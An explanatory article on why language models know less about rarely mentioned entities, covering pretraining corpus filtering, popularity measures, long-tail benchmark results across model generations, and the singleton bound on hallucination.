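# Gaps in what language models know about rarely mentioned entities, and how far different models share them

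## What a rare entity is, and what it means for models to share a gap

A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text called its pretraining corpus. This training teaches it facts about the people, places, works, events and organisations in that text, and it can later state many of them without searching the web or reading a document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. Models answer questions about well-documented entities far more reliably than questions about long-tail entities, the many entities that training text rarely mentions.

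Nuala Tierhan, an invented example, was an Irish architect who designed one small-town library. Four web pages mention her: a history of the library on the town council's site, two copies of that history on genealogy sites, and a short article in the Irish-language Wikipedia. All four give her birthplace as Sligo. If a user asks where Tierhan was born, a model may answer Sligo. It may instead name Dublin just as fluently, which is a hallucination, a false or invented claim stated as fact. Or it may abstain, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. None of these outcomes reliably shows what the model's weights store. The model could guess Sligo by luck without having stored anything about Tierhan, or it could have stored her birthplace but fail to produce it because the question is worded in an unfamiliar way.

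### How a corpus comes together

Most of the text in the corpora that outsiders can inspect comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes an archive of web pages. The best-documented recent example is the corpus behind Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 76.1% Common Crawl pages, 13.6% scientific PDFs, 6.89% code, and 0.04% Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Dolma v1.6, an older open corpus, has a similar mix, with 74.6% of its tokens from Common Crawl, 13.4% from code, 0.2% from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg and 0.1% from encyclopedias (*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, 2025).

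Those tiny shares understate how much Wikipedia contributes to training. In a shorter second stage of training, the Olmo 3 team added 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model had written from Wikipedia passages, more than Wikipedia itself contributed to the main stage. An entity with an English Wikipedia article can get this extra exposure, but Tierhan can't because it has no article.

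In such text, a few entities get a large share of the mentions and most get almost none, a pattern called a heavy-tailed distribution. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes the spread of facts in web text as approximately Zipfian. Under Zipf's law, the entity of rank *r* gets about *C*/*r*^*s* mentions, where *C* is the count for the most-mentioned entity and *s* is close to 1. Suppose that *s* is exactly 1, that there are ten million entities, and that the top one has ten million mentions. The thousandth entity then has 10,000 mentions, the millionth has ten and the last has one. The top thousand entities get about 45% of all mentions, while the bottom nine million share about 14%.

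Badhe and colleagues' survey treats low frequency as only part of what makes knowledge hard for a model. It also sorts rarely mentioned knowledge by the reason it is scarce, which can be language and dialect, culture and region, specialist fields such as rare diseases or local statutes, or time. Time covers both events after a model's training data ends and history that few people have put online. These categories overlap, so a minor Irish architect with an article only in Irish belongs to at least two.

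### What filtering and deduplication do to the tail

Raw web text contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and repetition, so developers discard most of it. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Filtering out spam, documents of extreme length, repetitive text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies to 9.8 billion. The team then cut long repeated passages from the remaining pages. A classifier scored each page for quality, and the team dropped the worst pages (the bottom 40% in one of its examples) and sampled the best up to seven times.

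Little text about Tierhan would survive this filtering. The language filter would remove the Irish-language article, and deduplication would remove the genealogy pages even if their headers differ. At most one page would remain, and it would still have to pass the quality classifier. The classifier's examples of good text came from instruction data, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, which a town council's history page does not much resemble.

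Heavy filtering is most likely to remove every page about an entity when there were few to begin with. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied a widely used pipeline, DCLM-Baseline, to a sample of Common Crawl, and 2.1% of the tokens remained. If a pipeline kept 2% of pages at random, an entity with a thousand pages would almost certainly keep some of them, while an entity with ten would lose all ten about 82% of the time. Real filters do not select pages at random, so two developers who ran the same classifier over the same crawl would lose the same entities, whereas two who each kept a random 2% would lose partly different ones.

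Dataset builders deliberately leave out some information about entities. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removed English Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people from its dataset so that models would memorise less about people who might object to errors.

It is less clear how much knowledge is lost with the discarded pages. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test of rare facts from pages that a standard quality filter rejects, arguing that these pages hold facts missing from the retained ones. Yet the three strongest models gave at least one correct answer on more than 97% of the questions. The team had kept only facts that it could also confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, so losing a page seldom meant losing the fact, as it would for an entity with no second source.

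Mohri and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the rejected text is useful. With enough training, their models of 330 million parameters or more predicted text better when trained on an unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. For the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that filtering might stop helping at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a million times the training compute that the usual formula gives for the larger Olmo 3 model. They measured average prediction error, which depends mostly on common material, so the result does not show that unfiltered training helps models learn about rare entities.

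Deduplication can help or harm a model. A news-agency story about a film star may appear on five hundred sites and shrink to one copy, while the library history shrinks from three copies to one, so Tierhan's absolute count falls but her share of the corpus rises. Badhe and colleagues note that aggressive deduplication can improve the retention of rare facts, but the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) cites warnings that it can harm quality, probably because the number of copies carries information. The amount of deduplication varies a good deal between corpora. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique.

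### How far corpora overlap

Open corpora share a source more than they share text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes public pretraining datasets as typically derived from Common Crawl, and the best-known ones (RedPajama, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline) all draw on it. Datasets also reuse each other's recipes. DCLM-Baseline uses the filtering rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, and Olmo 3 closely follows DCLM. Even so, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that it is possible to tell fairly reliably which of seven such datasets a passage came from, because different choices in text extraction, filtering and deduplication produce detectable differences in the text.

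Direct measurements of overlap depend on what counts as the same document. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) matched identical texts and found that half of RedPajama's unique documents came from C4, an older Common Crawl dataset. Overlap across three or more corpora was under 1% of the document groups in any corpus involved. Counting near-copies gives a higher figure. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) pooled seven Arabic corpora and removed near-duplicates, which cut the pool from 300.9 to 177.8 billion tokens. They read this as more than 40% duplication between sources, though joint deduplication also removes copies inside a single corpus, and one of the seven, CulturaX, is partly a merger of earlier collections. Of the remaining text, 54.1 billion tokens appeared in at least two corpora. About 70% of the distinct text was therefore in only one corpus, so a page about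 a rare entity could easily be in one developer's data and absent from another's.

Nobody outside the companies can make such a comparison for the leading commercial models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which must list all large public datasets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one, Common Crawl, within a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl and mentions unnamed datasets from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site HuggingFace, as well as physical texts that the company acquired. Neither document names Wikipedia, though both mention reference material. Both give the categories of sites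 that the company's own crawler visited but don't list the sites.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, had evaluated 38 public summaries of training content by August 2026. Most providers name Common Crawl without the version, and none lists the specific websites it crawled, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL grades the summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both get a D+ for usefulness, while the openly documented Swiss model Apertus gets an A+.

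We can therefore say that many developers draw on Common Crawl, but not whether two closed corpora both contain the library page or whether both developers' filters removed it. The same limit applies to studies of open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights but the training text often stays private. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, found heavily overlapping gaps in five such models. They regard these as what a common gap in web text would produce, but add that they observed the models' behaviour and not the corpora.

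### Measuring rarity

The most direct measure of rarity is a count in the corpus. For the question about Tierhan's birthplace, the relevant document count is the number of documents that mention both Tierhan and Sligo. Computing it requires access to the corpus and software that can identify which Sligo, or which of several people with the same name, a page refers to. The count only approximates how often the fact appears, since a page can mention the architect and the town without connecting them.

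Where the corpus is closed, or counting is too costly, researchers use popularity as a stand-in. One version is the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Another is the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as structured entries such as "place of birth: Sligo". Each can part company with the corpus count:

| Measure | What it counts | Where it can mislead |
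|---|---|---|
| Relevant document count | Documents that mention both the entity and the answer | Shared names; pages that mention both without stating the fact |
| Wikipedia page views | Readers' interest over some period | A person who becomes famous after the training data ends; an entity popular in one language and scarce in another |
| Wikidata statements | Structured entries that volunteers or programs have added | A minor asteroid with many entries from an imported catalogue and hardly any prose about it |

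Popularity is also a property of the entity, while a question asks about one fact. Pan and colleagues give the example of Mother Teresa, whose birth date most sources put at 26 August 1910 and a few at 27 August. The second date is a rare item about a common entity. This may partly explain why page views were a weak guide for Aijaz and colleagues, who drew their questions from Arabic Wikipedia. The share of facts that one model, Gemma-4-12B, almost never got right in Arabic fell only from 91% in the least-viewed tenth to 82% in the most-viewed. Badhe and colleagues object that frequency in general web text ignores importance, since a fact that is rare there may be basic in materials science or contract law.

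### Three questions about a shared gap

Saying that two models "share a gap" can mean that they lack the same facts, give the same wrong answer, or respond to missing knowledge in the same way, by inventing an answer or by abstaining. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose a tester writes ten questions about Nuala Tierhan and puts them to three pairs of models.

| Pair | Facts each model lacks | Questions on which both give a wrong answer | Behaviour where a fact is missing | What the pair has in common |
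|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both lack 1 to 8 | 7 and 8: different answers | A invents every time; B invents on 7 and 8 and abstains on the other six | The missing facts |
| C and D | C lacks 1 to 5; D lacks 4 to 8 | 4 and 5: the same answers | C invents every time; D invents on 4 and 5 and abstains on the other three | The wrong answers |
| E and F | E lacks 1 to 5; F lacks 4 to 8 | 4 and 5: different answers | Both invent every time | The response |

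C and D both lack the same two facts out of ten, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance for two models that each lack half, so their gaps are not shared in any interesting sense. But if question 4 asks for the birthplace and both answer Dublin, the most likely guess for an Irish architect, then they give the same wrong answer on every question they both get wrong.

The difference matters to anyone who checks one model against another. With A and B, the second opinion adds no knowledge, although B's abstentions are a useful warning. The answers from E and F contradict each other at every gap, so the user can see that something is wrong but not which answer to trust. C and D can often fill each other's gaps, but on questions 4 and 5 they give the same false answer, which looks like confirmation.

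## Accuracy measured against how often an entity is mentioned

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took factual questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted the documents in the training text that were relevant to each question and checked whether models did better when the count was higher.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

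The team ran 2.1 terabytes of text through an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database such as Wikidata. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text included the English part of the training data for BLOOM and all of the training data for GPT-Neo, two families of open models.

In every model tested, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. The largest, BLOOM-176B (176 billion parameters), answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Model size also affected accuracy. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

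These counts are rough. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something related. A question with ten relevant documents may therefore have only about three that state the answer. The researchers also discarded questions with no relevant documents, assuming that the linker had made a mistake. That assumption is probably right for most of these questions, but discarding them all means the curves start at one document and leave out facts that the corpus lacks.

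Accuracy depends on the question's entity and the answer appearing in the same document. Counting the documents that mention only one of them also predicts accuracy across the whole set, because famous entities tend to appear alongside many others. But among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, neither count predicted accuracy. For example, thousands of pages about Sligo would not help a model with Nuala Tierhan's birthplace if few of them mentioned her.

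Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rarely mentioned entities are harder in themselves. The human annotators of Natural Questions, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer. The researchers suggest that questions about rare entities are more often simple, and that shorter articles make the answer easier to find. These results rule out that the questions are harder to understand, but the facts may still be harder to memorise, perhaps because the names are unusual.

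### Removing the documents and training again

To deal with that possibility, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the Common Crawl dataset C4. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), picked 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on what was left and gave both models the same questions.

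The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This supports a causal link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy. Both models answered the same questions but had different training text, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap.

The test has two weaknesses. First, with 30% less text, the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had removed, so some of the drop could come from the shorter training. A control group of well-documented questions with their documents left in place would have shown how much. Second, the test provides little direct evidence about rare facts. The first model already did badly on questions with only a few relevant documents, so deleting those documents could hardly lower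 its score. The experiment shows that models learn common facts from the relevant documents, and it is reasonable to infer that they don't know rare facts because they saw too few such documents. Explaining why a handful of mentions is so often too few would take theory and controlled training.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared the corpora with each other by ranking TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each corpus. For the four large corpora (ROOTS, The Pile, C4 and OpenWebText), the rank correlations between pairs were 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Wikipedia's correlations with those four were 0.87 to 0.91. Two corpora can therefore have few identical pages and still cover the same subjects thinly, which bears directly on whether models share gaps. However, TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents,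 so these correlations don't show whether a fact that appears on one page in one corpus appears at all in another.

### What larger models gain on rare entities

On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match humans or a strong system trained for the task. (Their introduction gives 10^15 as an example.) Either number is more useful as a measure of how slowly accuracy improved than as a forecast. The BLOOM models span about two and a half orders of magnitude in size, and reaching 10^18 parameters means extending the line by nearly seven more. The estimate also assumes that only size changes, but later developers have changed the data and training methods too.

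Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about scale in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata entries, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 scored 19%.

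Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, describe scaling as highly beneficial for the long tail. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Natural Questions comes from a log of web searches, so even its rarest subjects are things somebody looked up, while PopQA samples from a database. Guessing also makes PopQA's low scores harder to interpret. Models can often infer a person's country from their name, and tend to give the most common answer when few are possible, such as "red" for a colour. If guesses account for much of a 15% score, it is hard to tell how much real knowledge a larger model has added.

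Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, tested 14 models on 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. They ranked entities by popularity, using measures such as citations or votes on the film database IMDb. They then divided the ranking into three tiers, called head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Almost all entities are in the tail, the least popular tier, including more than 99.9% of IMDb titles. Each question template appeared equally often in every tier, so a different mix of questions can't explain differences in accuracy between tiers.

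ChatGPT, in its version of March 2023, answered 29.4% of head questions correctly, 21.9% of torso questions and 9.5% of tail questions. The prompt invited models to reply "unsure", which ChatGPT did often, so these figures partly reflect caution. For the effect of size, Meta's LLaMA models are more useful because the larger ones almost never abstained:

| Model | Head accuracy | Torso accuracy | Tail accuracy |
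|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 19.0% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.0% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| LLaMA 33B | 26.0% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 25.9% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

Head accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, and tail accuracy rose by 3.3. The tail gained more in relative terms because it started so low, but even the largest model got more than nine in ten tail questions wrong. Accuracy did not improve between 33 and 65 billion parameters.

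### Page views and shared names

PopQA relies on page views, which may not closely track how often an entity appears in the training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could check this in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* because Olmo 3's training data is public. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. For each type they sampled 5,000 entities from Wikidata and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest.

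Page views and mentions had an average rank correlation of 0.76 across all the entities kept, but only 0.10 among the rarest 200 of each type, and practically zero for the rarest people. Leaving out the middle of the range raises the first figure, while looking only at the bottom narrows the range and lowers the others. Even so, page views fairly clearly separate famous entities from obscure ones but can barely rank the obscure ones. This kind of noise usually flattens a curve, so PopQA would probably have shown a steeper decline in accuracy if its designers had been able to count mentions in each model's corpus.

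An entity's popularity also depends on its readers' language. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, compared page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias and found a correlation of about 0.6 for rivers and car models but only 0.16 for natural disasters.

Ambiguous names are a more serious problem because an unclear question can make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) examined PopQA and two similar benchmarks and found that 8 to 30% of the long-tail questions referred to an entity whose name was not unique. Rewriting the questions to specify the entity improved accuracy by up to 24.7%. Systems that look up documents gained much more than models answering from their weights, so shared names probably explain only a modest part of the decline in parametric knowledge.

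One of Sun and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. They asked ChatGPT who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The expected answer was Stuart Woods, but ChatGPT named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. This was a mistake because the question gave the year. Without the year, Palahniuk would have been a good answer, but a grader would still have marked it wrong.

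### Recent models, tier by tier

Most of these early tests asked specific questions with short answers, but people often ask a model to tell them about something in general. RiDiC, a dataset by Braslavski and colleagues, tests this with 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They asked GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write about each one. Another model then split each response into individual claims, usually 25 to 30, and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. RiDiC divides the entities into tiers by the same one-third rule as *Head-to-Tail*, based on page views in 2024.

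The scores are for responses in English. "Wider evidence" means the checker could also use other Wikipedia pages found by searching for the entity's name.

| Model and subject | Head | Torso | Tail | Head, wider evidence | Tail, wider evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, cars | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
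| Llama, rivers | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Llama, disasters | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama, cars | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Qwen's scores were close to Llama's. Every model did worse on the tail, but GPT-5's scores fell proportionally less than the small models' did. With the wider evidence, though, GPT-5's gap between head and tail shrinks by close to half in all three subjects, mainly because its head scores fall. The checker gets only five paragraphs per claim, so material from other pages may have crowded out more useful text. For the small models, part of the change comes from higher tail scores. An obscure river's own article can be too short to confirm a true statement, which the checker then counts as unsupported.

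River lengths can be checked without a model judging the answers. Braslavski and colleagues extracted the length from each response and compared it with Wikidata. GPT-5's average error was about 10% for head rivers, 4% for torso rivers and 17% for tail rivers. Llama's errors were 7%, 11% and 63%, and Qwen's were 3%, 21% and 80%. Wikidata has mistakes (it gave the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, against 156 in Wikipedia), but the small models' errors on tail rivers are too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

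Precision covers only the facts a model writes, so a model could score well by writing very little. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, also measured how much of the available information a model produces (recall). They asked models to list all the facts they could about an entity, and built a set of reference facts from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the documents support, and recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's list covers. A separate model made these judgements and agreed with human raters about 80% of the time.

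For three models they split the results by the number of Wikidata statements about each entity, with 200 entities in each group:

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
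| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4 listed a smaller share of the facts about obscure entities than about famous ones, but what it did list was nearly as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 listed a smaller share and was also less reliable. Llama 4 Scout's results changed little, but its recall was so low even for the best-known entities that it had little room to fall.

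Some of the difference in recall between popularity groups may come from the prompt, which told models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed this guidance would write shorter lists for obscure entities even if it could produce more. When Giordano and Razniewski changed these numbers in a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's recall varied between about 21% and 27%. Even without this effect, a fact missing from a list may still be stored in the model's weights.

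Giordano and Razniewski tested nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on the same 200 random entities and combined precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. F1 rose from 0.135 to 0.443, though not steadily, and GPT-5 scored only 0.165. Only about 5% of the entities in the pool they sampled from have 50 or more Wikidata statements, and each entity counted about equally, so famous entities alone can't explain the improvement. Newer models seem to produce more about lesser-known entities than PopQA's nearly flat results would suggest. However, most of the variation in F1 came from recall, which depends on how readily a model states facts as well as on how many it has learned.

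Both benchmarks leave out the least documented entities. RiDiC excluded short, incomplete articles because they offered too little evidence to check a response. Wikidata lists about 426,000 rivers, but only 17,783 had an English article that passed this filter. *Beyond Questions* required a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten Wikidata statements. Tierhan would not qualify for either benchmark. The scores for "tail" entities therefore cover reasonably well-documented subjects, and accuracy is probably lower for the much larger number with less documentation.

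### The newest models on obscure questions

The available scores for the strongest current models come from benchmarks of difficult facts that don't sort entities by popularity. The most widely used is *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 questions selected and corrected from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Its questions cover details such as the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim and how many games a particular college basketball player played in one season.

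Most of the questions concern niche knowledge, but Haas and colleagues chose them for difficulty. Among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This leaves room for newer models to improve, but it also raises the share of questions that all three models missed. An estimate from this benchmark of how often models miss the same facts would therefore be too high, at least for those three.

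Scores have risen quickly. In 2025 Haas and colleagues measured 34.4% accuracy for GPT-4o, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a model without search can now answer most of these questions.

Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret because some models decline to answer far more often than others. Claude Opus 4 got only 19.2% of the questions right, but it attempted just 35.5% of them. It was right on 54.1% of those it attempted, almost the same share as GPT-5, which attempted nearly every question. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, found the same problem in newer models. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to guess and withdrew its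 earlier scores. Across the retested models, the average share of unanswered questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The earlier scores depend on how willing a model is to answer as well as on what it knows, and the new ones include more lucky guesses.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, takes the opposite approach with AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers and gives credit for abstaining. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many right answers as wrong ones gets 0. Claude 4.1 Opus once led with 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44. A model can raise its score by learning more facts or by declining to answer when it would have been wrong. The score doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the model improved on the rarest entities, so how steeply accuracy falls from often mentioned to rarely mentioned entities is less certain for GPT-6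 Astra than for GPT-5 or GPT-5.4.

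## Theory and controlled training: why facts seen a few times are lost

Statistical theory partly explains why a handful of relevant documents is so often too few, which Kandpal and colleagues' retraining test does not explain. The theory gives a minimum error rate on facts that follow no pattern. Training experiments with invented facts also show how many exposures it takes for a model to learn a fact, and how quickly it loses a fact seen only once.

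### Facts without a pattern

A model can add two numbers it has never seen together because the rules of arithmetic connect them to other sums. Birthdays have no such rules, so knowing a million other people's birthdays does not help with Nuala Tierhan's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call facts like birthdays arbitrary facts. In their definition, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely answers and independently of every other question. Each training example contains either that answer or "I don't know".

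The argument starts with judging whether a statement is valid, which is easier than writing a valid one. Half of the test statements are true and come from the training distribution, and the other half are false and picked at random. Any language model can be used as the judge because it assigns a probability to every statement. The judge accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise.

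Mistakes in judging imply mistakes in writing. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability of more than 1/|E| and will write it at least that often. Now suppose the judge rejects some true statements that make up 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, which here means that low-probability statements are as common in its output as in the training text, they also make up 10% of its output. True statements can fill hardly any of that 10%, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. False statements must fill the rest. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

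error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it. The 2 appears because true and false statements each make up only half of the judge's test.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain, although Kalai and colleagues argue that grading that rewards guessing discourages this.

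### The singleton bound

With arbitrary facts, the judge can't tell true statements from false ones when the training text never gave the answer. The size of the problem depends on how much text of the same kind is about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. Nobody can count these people directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the share of text about them. If one of *N* birthday statements is removed at random, it is about somebody absent from the others exactly when it was a singleton, a fact that appears once. The share of the statements that are singletons is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new, which statisticians call the missing mass.

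Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first connected this Good-Turing estimate to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and can abstain. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99% over the random facts and training examples,

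error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a base model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The full bound is lower. It subtracts 0.5 percentage points because each birthday has 364 wrong answers, and a further amount that shrinks as the number of birthday statements grows. With a billion statements, that amount is another 0.5 points, which leaves a floor of about 19% before any allowance for miscalibration. With only a million, it is almost 12 points and the floor drops to about 8%, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for very large samples.

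The formula calculates the singleton rate over statements rather than people. If eight of ten statements give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give the birthday of a different minor architect, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate is also weighted by how often questions about each person come up. A benchmark that asks about every person once would give obscure people much more weight, so its error rate could be far above the floor.

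The errors that the bound makes unavoidable concern people whom the training text never covered, and singletons only serve to estimate how many there are. A learner that memorised every birthday it saw and guessed evenly among the dates for everyone else would know all the singletons and still make about as many errors as the bound requires. Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get this close to the bound. Kalai and Vempala say that there is no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once, and suggest limited model capacity as one other cause. If one page about Tierhan survives filtering and a model still can't say where she was born, the singleton bound does not explain that failure.

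### How far the assumptions hold

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the original bound: each document contains one statement, the training text contains no falsehoods, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Assuming no falsehoods is conservative, because errors in real text would probably make a model do worse.

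The assumption of equal likelihood is harder to accept. It suits birthdays, but an Irish architect is more likely to come from Dublin than from most other places, so a model will sometimes correctly guess the birthplace of someone it has never read about. Uzunoglu and colleagues studied scientific fields where some unseen statements are more plausible than others, and found that models trained on data with more singletons produced more correct new results, such as chemical formulas with specified properties. *Innovation* (2026) raises a different problem. If some unseen facts can be much more probable than others, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out.

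Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the singleton rate. They first trained bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records each. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from almost nothing to about 50%. The bound allows this share to be lower than the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose. When they fine-tuned small transformer models on invented biographies, fewer singletons again meant fewer false statements.

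The error rate can also change without any change in the singleton rate. In T5-small, a small Google model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. Late repetition increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. Two models trained on the same facts can therefore hallucinate at different rates, depending on other choices their developers make.

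### Storage capacity and exposures

A model has a limited number of weights, so it can store a limited number of facts. Researchers measure this capacity in bits, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. A day and month of birth take about 8.5 bits, since 2^8.5 is roughly 365.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which together held 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Because the details were random, a model could predict them well only by storing them, so the researchers could calculate the number of bits it had stored from its prediction errors.

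When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models at every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is any statement of the fact, usually in new wording, so a fact can get 1,000 exposures in a single pass through a large corpus.

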